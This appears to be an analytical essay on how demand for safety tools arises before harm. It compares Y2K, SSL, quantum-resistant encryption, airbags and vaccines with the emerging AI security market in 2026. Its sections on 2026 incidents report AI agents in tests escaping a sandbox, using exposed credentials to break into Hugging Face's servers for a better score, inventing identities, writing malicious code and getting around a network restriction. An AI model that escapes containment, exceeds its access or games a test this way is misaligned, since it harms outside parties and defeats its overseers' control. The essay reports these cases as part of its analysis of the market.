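When 2000 arrived, most American failures were minor, local and brief, and other countries had fewer problems than experts had predicted, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (2000). People have argued ever since about whether the repairs worked or were never necessary. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, credited the smooth transition to cooperation between Congress, agencies and companies, according to Government Executive's *Leadership emerges as Y2K's lesson learned* (2000). Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the problem, argued that company boards would never have let managers waste hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). The article adds that the subcommittee did not know whether agencies had wasted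 some of the money and probably would not investigate.

Horn's argument is weak because boards were listening to the same consultants and regulators as the government. Also, a director who refused to spend while every competitor was spending would have taken the blame alone if something failed.

The sceptics' best evidence is that countries that spent far less also had few failures. A news story reproduced in the Cult Education Institute's *When does the new millennium begin?* suggests, as an explanation, that Americans relied on computers more. Other countries also used software that American companies had already repaired, so they got some of the benefit free. Still, the comparison suggests that checking everything was worth little more than repairing the essential systems and fixing the rest as it broke. It is much weaker evidence on whether banks needed to repair their ledgers. Some of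 the money also bought newer computers that companies would have wanted eventually.

The episode had drawbacks for sellers, because nobody needed the service after 2000 and many customers later felt they had paid for a false alarm.

### Encryption that made a sale possible

In August 1994, a customer bought a Sting CD from NetMarket, an early online shop, in one of the first encrypted sales on the web. According to The History of the Web, the customer had to install a special browser that ran only on Unix, and phoned one of the founders for help.

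Netscape gave away its browser and hoped to earn money from web servers, according to Columbia University's *TLS*, a set of lecture slides. Shops had little reason to buy a server if customers were afraid to type in a card number, and people already worried about hackers. Netscape therefore built SSL, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Engineer Kipp Hickman designed and wrote the first version in three months, Feisty Duck reports, and Netscape released it to the public in March 1995. At launch, Netscape charged about $1,500 for a plain server and $5,000 for one with encryption.

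Hardly anyone had lost money through an online card payment by then, because there had hardly been any such payments. The fear alone was enough to stop sales, and lost sales cost a shop money. The purchase rule for a tool of this kind needs an extra term:

*p* × *L* × *d* + profit on the sales it makes possible > *c*

Suppose 1,000 people a year would buy from an online shop only if it had encryption, at a profit of $10 each. Encryption is then worth $10,000 a year to the shop, even if the owner thinks no hacker will ever attack it. Unlike the buyer of a tool that only prevents losses, the owner doesn't have to estimate the chance of a rare event and will know within weeks whether sales have gone up.

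But a shop that buys security to reassure customers needs only as much as will reassure them. American law already limited a cardholder's liability for fraud to $50, and O'Reilly, a publisher of computing manuals, points out that the banks had vetted the merchants. Netscape nevertheless told shoppers in its marketing to avoid any shop without a secure server. In September 1995, two Berkeley students showed that Netscape's browser chose its secret keys so predictably that they could work them out, yet the web shops kept selling. SSL also protects a card number only on its way to the shop. Criminals later stole tens of millions of card numbers from retailers' own computers, which customers could not see and had not thought to ask about.

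### Encryption against a machine that does not exist

Browsers and servers have long agreed on secret keys using methods that a large enough quantum computer could break, as the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, confirmed in 2026 that nobody had built such a computer. Its *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that 15 is the largest number a quantum computer has factored without cheating.

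The danger is not entirely in the future, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once the machine exists. Michele Mosca, another mathematician, turned this into a simple test. An organisation is already too late if

years its data must stay secret + years it needs to switch > years until the machine arrives

Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 20 years and would need four years to change its encryption. If a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 2040, 14 years from now, the hospital should have started the change ten years ago. Someone with that computer could read recordings of anything the hospital sent under the old encryption after 2020, while those records still had to be private.

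In 2016, NIST, the US standards institute, began looking for replacements for encryption that quantum computers could break. Cryptographers submitted 82 schemes, and others spent years trying to break them. NIST published the first three standards on 13 August 2024 (National Quantum Initiative, *NIST Releases Post-Quantum Encryption Standards*, 2024) and encouraged administrators to start switching (NIST, 2024). The remedy was therefore ready before any known loss, and public money paid for much of the preparation.

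Governments then set dates. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June order, gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to protect the exchange of keys in their most sensitive systems, and another year to replace digital signatures, which prove who is at the other end of a connection. It also gives officials until December 2026 to propose a rule that would bind government contractors by the end of 2030. Entrust's *2026 Global State of Post-Quantum and Cryptographic Security Trends* (2026) lists British guidance to finish a plan by 2028 and move critical systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2031, and European guidance to move high-risk uses by 2030. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* sets a 2029 target for the company itself.

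Progress on the switch depends on who had to act. Chrome turned on quantum-resistant key exchange for desktop users in March 2024, before the standards were final, and the other main browsers followed. Goldberg and Voci report in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* that it protected over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare by mid-2026. Browser users did not decide to buy anything, and Cloudflare does not charge customers extra for the protection.

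In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a million websites three times between July 2025 and March 2026. Two companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the quantum-resistant connections they found. A country's official timetable for switching to quantum-resistant encryption had little to do with how many of its sites had switched. This is weak evidence against deadlines, because most were only advisory and all were years away, but it shows that announcing one isn't enough to make companies move early.

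Adoption of post-quantum cryptography is much slower where each organisation has to do the work itself. *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) found support in 44.0 per cent of British organisations' web services but only 6.4 per cent of their mail services, and a single provider accounted for nearly all of the mail services that had it. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (Haque, Vinberg and colleagues, 2026) tested web servers directly, without going through a service such as Cloudflare, and found support in only 9.1 per cent. About 17 per cent of technology companies had at least one server with support, compared with almost none in healthcare and law.

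Hospitals and law firms hold some of the information that must stay secret longest, so by Mosca's test they should have moved first. But their patients and clients would bear much of the loss from a leak, which might be discovered only after today's managers had retired. Some may have partial protection from a service in front of their servers.

Companies give a rosier account of themselves. In a survey for *The Quantum Execution Gap* (2026) by DigiCert, which sells certificates, the files that prove a website's identity, 87 per cent of IT and security leaders said that they were planning, testing or implementing the change. Only 7 per cent said that more than half of their certificates were quantum-safe. Even that looks high, because the British measurements found no quantum-resistant signature on any certificate, although respondents may have counted certificates on internal systems. ITPro's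 *Nearly half of enterprises aren't prepared for quantum cybersecurity threats* describes another survey, in which 33 per cent of security leaders planned to respond when the risk was more immediate and 24 per cent were waiting to see what other companies did.

EFF's *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026) compares the quantum deadline with the year 2000 but calls the analogy imperfect. Unlike the year 2000, the quantum deadline can move. In June 2025, a researcher cut the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break widely used encryption from 20 million qubits, its basic components, to under one million. By Cloudflare's rough guess, that one result would bring the danger forward from 2052 to 2045 if engineers doubled the number of qubits every 18 months. A company that planned to start at the last moment could therefore start too late.

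### Airbags that arrived before their mandate

Car crashes were a visible harm long before General Motors offered airbags, but few customers were ready to buy them. GM first put airbags in 1,000 cars, which it placed in fleets that drove long distances. Over about a year and more than 19 million miles, the bags inflated as intended in nine crashes and went off once by mistake. GM then offered airbags as an option on large Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs from the 1974 to 1976 model years. It had prepared to equip 100,000 cars a year but sold about 10,000 in total.

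GM withdrew the airbag option because too few people bought it to justify the cost. According to MotorBiscuit, GM had told senators that an airbag would cost around $200, at a time when a federal standard was due to require all cars from the 1976 model year to have protection that worked without any action by the driver. The government then postponed the requirement, so GM had to sell a product meant for a compulsory market to buyers who were free to refuse it.

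It is hard to know how much those people disliked airbags because, as with Ford's seat belts, the sales figures could reflect either weak demand or a half-hearted offer. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System*, a study based on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers, concluded that sellers would first have to ease buyers' fears and their doubts that airbags were worth the money. The study was meant to support the government's airbag policy, which created an incentive to blame the marketing. Critics went further and accused GM of discouraging interest on purpose. Buyers of small cars couldn't order an airbag at all.

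The small market also made it impossible to give buyers the proof they wanted that airbags saved lives. Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, counted over 400 million miles driven by GM's airbag cars and said that this was too little for any statistical conclusion about safety. About 3.3 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States at the time, so only about 13 deaths would be expected over that distance. If airbags prevented a quarter of them, the difference would be about three deaths, which could easily be due to chance.

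In *Is GM Full of Hot Air?*, Nader describes how GM promised airbags in its large 1982 cars to meet a new federal rule but dropped the plan within months. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983. The rule that finally took effect, starting with some 1987 models, let carmakers use automatic seat belts instead of airbags. GM began selling airbags again with its 1988 models, and in 1991 Congress required them in all new cars by the 1998 model year, 24 years after GM first offered them.

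### When buyers pay before the harm

| Case | Date of the harm | Mandate | Sales lost without the tool | Who bore the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repairs | Fixed | Yes, for banks and some others | Some | Mostly the buyer | Nearly every large organisation paid |
| SSL | None | None | Many | Shops, banks and customers | Shops paid extra for it |
| Quantum-resistant key exchange | Uncertain | Mostly from 2030 | Few so far | Often patients or clients | Common where a large supplier switched it on |
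| GM airbags, 1974–76 | None | Postponed | None | Mostly the buyer | About 10,000 cars |

The airbag case shows that bearing the loss is not enough to make someone pay for safety, because drivers declined to pay for airbags even though their own lives were at risk. In each of the two clear successes, delay had immediate consequences because there was a fixed deadline or because customers would not buy until the safety work was done.

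AI risks rarely come with a date, and nobody can predict when an agent will first do serious damage. Developers do schedule model releases and might buy tests to prepare for them, but they can also release a model without the tests. The closest parallel is the threat quantum computers pose to encryption. Experts broadly agree on that danger but disagree about the year it will arrive, and most organisations that have to act for themselves are still waiting.

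A government can set a deadline by passing a law. A vendor that builds for that deadline takes the same gamble GM did, and a start-up would be less able than GM to survive a postponement.

The threat of lost sales is a more promising reason for companies to buy safety tools before harm occurs. A bank might refuse to let a supplier's AI agent near customer accounts until the supplier can show how it controls the agent. The bank can do this without having suffered a loss, just as online shoppers in 1995 had not. But the supplier will buy whatever satisfies the bank, and the bank will ask only about risks it has thought of. A bank that worries about leaks won't ask for a monitor that detects agents' false reports of their work if it has never considered that problem. Customers also won't demand protection for outsiders unless harm to those outsiders would embarrass the customers too.

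Buyers bear the loss when an agent deletes their files or leaks their data, but they bear little or none of it when the harm falls on other people or is spread across everyone.

Another advantage of the year 2000 fault was that a company could safely trigger the failure in its own systems. Companies can also test their own AI agents, with staged errands like those in *AgentDecept*. A failed test could create demand, but a pass is much weaker evidence than it was for a payroll program, because models can sometimes tell a test from real use.

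The quantum case shows another route, in which a few suppliers protect everyone by default. AI developers could do the same with monitoring, since thousands of deployers use their models. But Cloudflare and Google could spread the cost of the new encryption over an enormous number of connections, and the encryption slowed those connections very little. A monitor that adds several per cent to the cost of running an agent would be harder to give away. A developer might also underinvest in monitoring because deployers would keep part of the benefit, which is the reason Tsoy identified.

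By these standards, customers could buy protection against leaks and destructive mistakes before most of them have suffered any loss. Protection against an AI system that escapes control meets none of the conditions unless a government imposes one.

### What a tool is worth while it waits

Vaccine research done before Covid-19 shows how much time early work can save once a danger arrives. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. By 13 January, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the company Moderna had settled on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December. The fastest vaccine developed before then, for mumps, took about four years.

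Two older pieces of research made this speed possible. Scientists at NIH and several universities who studied MERS, a related disease first identified in 2012, had found that the protein on the virus's surface changes shape, and that two small alterations would hold it in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania had shown how to alter mRNA, the molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein, so that the body tolerates it better.

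This research explains only part of why a Covid vaccine took years less to develop than a mumps vaccine. Governments also spent heavily in 2020 to run trials and build factories at the same time, and Covid was so common that trials quickly had enough cases to show whether the vaccines worked. The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine worked without the two alterations to the protein, although it too grew out of earlier research, including a vaccine for MERS. But the German company CureVac tried unaltered mRNA and reached only about 48 per cent protection in its main trial, though a lower dose and newer variants of the virus may explain part of the gap. The early work probably saved at least several months and improved the first vaccines as well.

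Several months mattered a great deal, because COVID-19 vaccines prevented an estimated 14.4 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.2 million a month (Watson et al., 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*).

Covid-19 vaccines had no customers before the disease existed, so governments and investors paid for the underlying research. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani and colleagues, 2023) traces $337 million of American public money to this work before the pandemic, from NIH, the Defense Department and the agency that prepares for medical emergencies. That is about 1 per cent of the $31.9 billion total, most of which bought doses. Private investors also put large sums into Moderna before 2020, hoping to profit from other medicines, including cancer treatments. Their money let Moderna keep developing the technology it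 later used in its covid-19 vaccine.

A more finished product, a vaccine against SARS, did worse. A team in Houston under Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi developed it after the 2003 outbreak ended and had manufactured a batch by 2016, but they could not find anyone to pay for trials in people, and it stayed in a freezer. When Covid arrived, nobody knew whether the vaccine was safe or effective in humans. The team had to adapt its method to the new virus, and India authorised the resulting vaccine only in December 2021, a year after the first mRNA vaccines were authorised.

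GM's airbags sold poorly, but their use by a few thousand early customers revealed a danger in the device before carmakers installed it in millions of cars. *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) reviewed serious injuries in the GM cars, many of them in minor or moderate crashes, and linked them to people sitting too close to the bag when it inflated. The industry did not make full use of the warning, and in the 1990s inflating airbags killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

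The general methods behind the mRNA vaccines were still useful against a virus their inventors had never seen, while the Houston vaccine needed redesigning and GM's production line stood idle. An AI safety company must similarly choose between a method that might work on many future models and a product that fits today's agents. The product is easier to sell now, but it may need rebuilding by the time a more dangerous model creates demand for it.

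## What companies have paid for in AI safety, before and after the incidents of 2026

Products made for today's AI agents could find customers even before July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. If AI follows the earlier safety markets, demand should have risen sharply after such a public failure. The evidence since then covers only a few months and comes largely from sellers and investors, but it gives some idea of who reacted and what they wanted to buy.

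### The market before July 2026

The most thorough count of sellers comes from Britain. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance there and added £1.01 billion in value to the economy. Value added is sales minus what the firms paid others for goods and services, so their sales were higher. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, accounting for £360 million. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 firms with a wider range of business and 33 companies that worked on assurance in-house. Some of the £1.01 billion therefore probably did not come from outside customers.

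DSIT calculated that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years, at about 18.5 per cent a year. Less than a year later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) forecast over £18.8 billion for 2035, or growth of about 30 per cent a year. The higher figure depends on Britain overcoming the barriers to widespread adoption of AI, so it is mainly a forecast of how much AI British companies will use. More AI means more systems to check, but the forecast is little evidence that anyone will pay more to check each one.

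DSIT estimated that demand for AI assurance was between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion below what it could be. It blamed buyers' limited knowledge of AI's risks, the rules that applied to them and what assurance could do. Only 44 per cent of the business leaders it surveyed felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations. Demand was strongest in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies were already used to paying for similar checks.

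The roadmap reports that sellers were short of people with the right mix of skills, and that customers would not show auditors enough of their systems for a proper check. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The government set up an £11 million fund for new ways to assure highly capable AI, with applications opening in spring 2026. The fund was only about 1 per cent of the market's estimated value, but it offered public money for tools that few private customers were asking for.

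Security departments had also begun to budget for AI. Help Net Security's *Cyber valuations climb as capital concentrates, AI security expands* (2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of 3,887 executives in which AI, including both tools that do security work and protection for AI systems, topped planned security spending for 2026. DataTribe, which invests in young security companies, compared the survey with 98 cybersecurity start-ups that had raised seed rounds, their first substantial investment, in 2025, and AI came top there too.

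By the second quarter of 2026, AI security was the largest category of cybersecurity seed investment, with close to a quarter of the deals, and all but one of the companies in it were building protection for agents, according to DataTribe figures in Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). In a survey of security chiefs published in May by the investor Notable Capital (2026), over 70 per cent had AI agents in production and more than half described their tools for securing AI as early-stage or immature, so at least a fifth were running agents without tools they considered mature.

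Some of this early demand came after harm. Companies had already seen AI systems leak data and follow instructions from attackers. At the end of May, someone took over an old White House Instagram account by asking Meta's AI recovery tool for a password reset link, which it sent without checking that the email address belonged to the account. A company that bought access controls in June 2026 could have been responding to losses like these at other companies.

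Meanwhile, larger security firms were buying the specialists. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which scans AI models for tampering. Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, whose software blocks *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a text hijack the AI that reads it. F5, which sells technology for delivering and securing applications, agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI*. That was more than four times the roughly $40 million CalypsoAI had raised. These purchases suggest that the larger firms expect their customers to want the products. They also mean that founders who build early can earn a return by selling their company before many customers have bought its tool.

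Some developers added safeguards only after harm to other people became public. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company added protections for teenagers within months, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing by its chatbot Grok after users made sexualised pictures of real women and of children, and regulators began investigating. Both companies changed their own products when lawsuits or regulators threatened to make them bear more of the harm. These changes protected users but did not necessarily create sales for outside safety firms.

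### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Help Net Security reports that the models escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, through a previously unknown flaw in its software. They then used exposed credentials to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better test score. Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (定焦One, 2026), a Chinese article on the business of controlling AI, adds that OpenAI had lowered the models' safety restrictions for the test, and that the agents ran code on dozens of servers and took complete control of one.

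METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to 定焦One. Anthropic's agents took 17 of those actions, including inventing online identities and writing malicious code designed to trick people into approving it.

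The break-in visibly harmed Hugging Face, and this harm was external because Hugging Face had no part in the test. OpenAI also suffered some harm, through the investigation and the damage to its reputation. Other companies that use agents lost nothing, so for them the break-in was a warning.

### What OpenAI looked for afterwards

OpenAI reacted the most, and it wanted interpretability software, which most companies do not buy. During the summer, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, a start-up that makes such software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI was trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

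ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. The proposed price was more than four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in February, when it raised $150 million. Goodfire's managers did not agree to a sale, because they thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and served several AI developers.

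In November, OpenAI instead announced what it calls embedded assessments with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, another organisation that studies AI models. Outside researchers can examine unfinished versions of models, training data, source code and monitoring systems over a long period. Goodfire's staff will study signals inside a model as it trains, looking for behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its earlier use of outside testers. The new arrangement gives them much deeper access, but it does not necessarily mean that OpenAI is paying them.

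Developers also paused work for safety reasons. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around a network restriction, the company said it would pause training and testing of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Idle computers and late releases could easily cost a developer more than a safety tool would, but companies that sell safety tools earn nothing from these pauses.

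OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence that an incident can create demand for tools that examine a model's reasons for acting. It also fits the pattern in the flood insurance records, where communities that flooded reacted more than those that saw the flood on television. But only a few companies train models advanced enough to need this kind of investigation. One executive proposed the $5 billion in the middle of a crisis, so it doesn't show what several developers will pay for the software each year.

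### What investors did

Investors put $5.26 billion into cybersecurity worldwide in the third quarter, nearly twice as much as in the second quarter and the most since 2022, according to Pinpoint Search Group, a recruitment firm that tracks funding. Jewish News' *Israeli cyber startups attract nearly half of all global sector funding* (2026) reports that Israeli companies received 46 per cent of the money, and that about 20 of their 26 funding rounds went to companies working on AI agents, machine identities or infrastructure for AI.

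The second quarter was unusually weak, so the doubling in the third can't simply be credited to the break-in. Pinpoint's total for the first nine months was $12.7 billion, according to JNS's *Made in Israel* (2026). If the second quarter brought in about $2.7 billion, the first must have brought in about $4.7 billion. The third quarter was therefore only about a tenth above the first, which ended more than three months before the break-in. In the third quarter, Island and Cyera each raised $400 million, together 15 per cent of the total, and both companies sell much more than protection for AI.

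Funding rounds also take time to arrange. Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, announced a $125 million round on 3 August, about three weeks after the break-in, but its investors had probably been considering the company well before July. Rounds that closed later in the year are better evidence of a reaction to the break-in, though many other events by then may also have influenced them.

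AI security's share of cybersecurity seed deals rose from close to 25% in the second quarter to more than a third in the next, according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). The total number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly over the same period, so investors seem to have moved money from other kinds of security. The numbers are small. DataTribe's comparison for 2025 covered 98 companies, or about 25 per quarter. At that rate, 25% of the deals would be about six companies and a third would be about eight, so two more AI security deals would explain most of the change.

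Even a large, lasting rise in funding would show only what investors expect customers to buy later. An investor who thought nobody would pay until a much worse accident might still fund a company now, so that it would have a product ready when the accident happened. The Israeli news site CTech questions how many of the new companies can turn investment into paying customers, since so many work on similar problems. DataTribe also found that companies now need around $3 million in annual recurring revenue to raise a strong next round, compared with about $1 million a few years ago. Many seed-funded companies will therefore soon have to find buyers.

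### What customers spent

Revenue measures demand more directly, because it comes from paying customers. HiddenLayer (2026), which protects AI models and agents, announced in September that its recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year and that it had signed over 50 new customers for its main product, including banks, insurers, airlines, pharmaceutical companies and US defence and intelligence agencies. The company also raised $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026) cites an interview in which HiddenLayer's chief executive said its recurring revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars, so it was probably below $10 million a year earlier.

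Most of that growth probably came before the break-in. A company that grows tenfold in a year at a steady rate has grown nearly sevenfold after ten months, and the first ten months of HiddenLayer's year ended at the beginning of July. HiddenLayer's figures are therefore good evidence that large organisations were already buying protection for AI in early 2026, but they provide very little evidence about whether the break-in made those organisations buy more. The company also announced the figures itself, when it had a new investment to publicise.

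In HiddenLayer's survey, nearly a third of organisations were unsure whether they had suffered an AI-related breach. These organisations may have had losses that were not visible to anyone who controls a budget.

Forecasts try to cover the whole market. Articles about AI security often give its size in 2027 as $4.8 billion, a figure from the research firm Gartner (2026). Gartner expects companies to spend $2.8 billion in 2026 on what it calls securing AI, 83 per cent more than in 2025, and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Its named categories for 2026 are:

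- AI application security, $508 million
- control of how AI is used, $433 million
- governance platforms, which help companies manage their AI in line with regulations, $275 million
- gateways, which control the traffic between AI models and other software, $251 million

The remaining $1.4 billion, nearly half the total, falls under "other". The published table doesn't show how much of that, if any, is for checking whether AI systems deceive their users.

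Tarre (2026), in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*, explains that Gartner separates tools that protect AI from security products that use AI. Gartner's separate forecast for the latter starts at $49 billion in 2026. Confusing the two would make the market for protecting AI look about 17 times its size. Protecting AI accounts for only a little over 1 per cent of the $247.5 billion that Gartner expects companies and consumers to spend on information security in 2026.

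Gartner updated its wider security forecast on 24 September, more than two months after the break-in. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026) compares it line by line with the June edition. Adjusted for exchange rates, the forecast rose in only one of 41 categories, firewall equipment, because many existing firewalls cannot handle the coming change to quantum-resistant encryption. Gartner left its forecast for the category that includes securing AI unchanged to the dollar.

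Gartner's analysts therefore raised their forecast for a danger with official deadlines but not for one that had just made headlines. They may have seen no change in what customers planned to buy, already expected such fast growth that one incident made no difference, or had too little time to collect new evidence. Because a forecast is an informed opinion about future spending, an unchanged one is weak evidence that buyers did not react.

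| Measure | Before the break-in | Afterwards | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity funding (Pinpoint) | About $4.7bn in the first quarter and $2.7bn in the second | $5.26bn in the third | The second quarter was weak, and a few large rounds affect the total |
| AI security's share of cybersecurity seed deals (DataTribe) | Close to a quarter | Over a third | Probably a difference of a few companies |
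| Gartner's outlook for the category that includes securing AI | June forecast | Unchanged in September | Analysts may react late |
| Value put on Goodfire | $1.25bn in February | Over $5bn in OpenAI's proposal | No sale took place |

HiddenLayer is not in the table because its yearly growth figure covers months both before and after the break-in. A better comparison would use monthly sales from many vendors, split by product, and renewals a year later.

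### A warning that moved budgets without any damage

Security budgets had already begun to change in April, which is another problem for all the comparisons above. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company released it only to a small group of partners. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) cites another article in The Information, which reported that the announcement set off a rush for AI security tools at the expense of older software. Companies reportedly started spending in response to a danger Anthropic had demonstrated, before anyone had used the model to hurt them.

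Share prices also rose. IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports that by November, CrowdStrike's shares had risen by about 124 per cent since the announcement and Palo Alto Networks' by about 100 per cent, far more than technology shares in general. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and much else happened in those seven months. But Palo Alto Networks raised its outlook for the year in November, which suggests that its customers were spending more.

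If budgets did shift in April, the shift is one of the best examples of demand before harm in the AI market. It was an easy case because the buyers would bear most of the loss from a hack, had seen ordinary cyberattacks for decades, and already had security budgets. They could also see the danger by running an AI model on their own software and looking at the flaws it found. Reported flaws in the main US database rose to nearly 17,500 in October, about four times the number a year earlier.

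Protection also became cheaper. Erik Bernhardsson, a founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, told Dotan and colleagues that his company now used AI models in place of some expensive security consultants. Another founder said that continuous monitoring had become worth the cost. In the purchase rule, *c* fell while *p* rose, so these companies might have bought more security even if they had not become more afraid.

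Companies mostly bought defence against people who attack with AI, not protection against faults in their own AI systems. For example, Armadin raised $255.5 million in October for AI agents that search a customer's systems for weaknesses the way hackers would, according to Reuters' *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026).

### What happened when the attacks came

In October 2026, companies needed protection at the same time as everyone else. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes several serious incidents within a few days, including two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that around 70 per cent of websites reportedly use. Researchers found the flaws with the help of AI, and details leaked before a patch was ready. On 29 October, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

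Most of the 16 technology, insurance and cybersecurity companies that Reuters surveyed about the month reported 30 to 100 per cent more attacks than a year earlier or than in other months of 2026, according to LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026). Sygnia, an Israeli firm that helps companies respond to attacks, turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year, because its teams were already at their limit. At Wiz, a security company that Google owns, requests for investigations tripled.

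Not every company saw a rise. Rapid7 counted 41 per cent more attacks but no more critical incidents than before. Sophos and Huntress had about as many cases as a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23 per cent more hours. October was therefore probably less extreme across the industry than the worst accounts suggest.

The victims were willing to pay Sygnia for help but could not get it, because no firm can train experienced investigators in a week. Software should be easier to supply quickly, but it can also run short. Corma, a company that uses AI to defend against cyberattacks, launched in August and raised $125 million in November. It said demand had jumped after October and that it had a waiting list because it could not get enough computing power, according to PYMNTS's *Corma Raises $125 Million to Scale AI Cybersecurity* (2026). Start-ups often claim to have more customers than they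 can serve, so this is weaker evidence than Sygnia's account. Still, both firms had a working service before October, and a firm that started building one in November would have been no use to these customers.

### Customers in China who were still waiting

The reaction was much weaker among the Chinese companies that 定焦One described in September. Liu Yan, the founder of an AI security start-up, said that many companies had not yet made real use of AI in their business, so they had no reason to budget for securing it. An engineer who builds agents compared safety to preventing disease, which everybody thinks is important but few people spend much on until they are ill. The article concludes that there is no large-scale paying demand yet, and the two insiders it cites expect serious losses or compulsory standards to change that.

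Liu pointed out that passengers could once take any power bank on a plane, but safety certification gradually became compulsory. She thinks a similar rule for AI would make testing necessary, as insurers' conditions or audit laws might elsewhere. Her company is developing a product and filing patents now, hoping that larger companies will have to work with it once they take the problem seriously.

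These are the opinions of two people, and Liu's business would gain from compulsory standards. Both also describe a market that is just starting to use AI, so the lack of demand may have little to do with how Chinese managers think about risk. An agent that can only answer questions cannot delete a database, but once a company lets it change records or make payments, the possible loss grows, and so does the value of a tool that prevents it. Companies will have to give AI more to do if AI security revenue in China is to grow as the research firm IDC forecasts in the article, by about 50 per cent a year to 34 billion yuan in 2030.

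### What sells, and what has few buyers

Most of the products that companies buy or investors fund limit what an agent can reach, stop data from leaking, or watch for actions the agent should not take. Zenity controls what an agent may do before it acts. Obsidian Security, which raised $85 million in August, watches agents inside business software for improper access to source code and customer records. HiddenLayer looks for prompt injection, misuse of tools and unauthorised actions. In July, Cyera agreed to buy Oasis Security, which manages the digital identities of software, for $1 billion.

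These products prevent losses that would fall mainly on the buyer, and a security department can pay for them from its existing budget. Buyers also have some evidence that they work. In figures from Help Net Security, the rate of security incidents was below 20 per cent when agents were restricted to the access they need, compared with more than two-thirds when they were not. Companies that restrict their agents may also be more careful in other ways, so the restriction probably explains only part of the difference. But a security chief has no comparable evidence to justify buying a tool that detects deception.

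Tools for detecting whether a model is deceptive, or for controlling one that resists, have very few customers. The clearest recent interest came from OpenAI, after its models had broken into another company. Most founders who spoke to Dotan and colleagues in September, at the height of a public argument about whether AI might kill everyone, were thinking about cybersecurity. This is sensible for a start-up that uses other companies' models, because it could lose its customer data next week but could do little by itself about a developer that loses control of an advanced model.

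The products that sell offer some protection against more serious dangers. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face, so better control of those credentials would have made the attack harder regardless of the agents' goal. This supports Hobbhahn's argument that the two kinds of safety overlap. But the agents also escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and companies can't write access rules for routes they don't know about.

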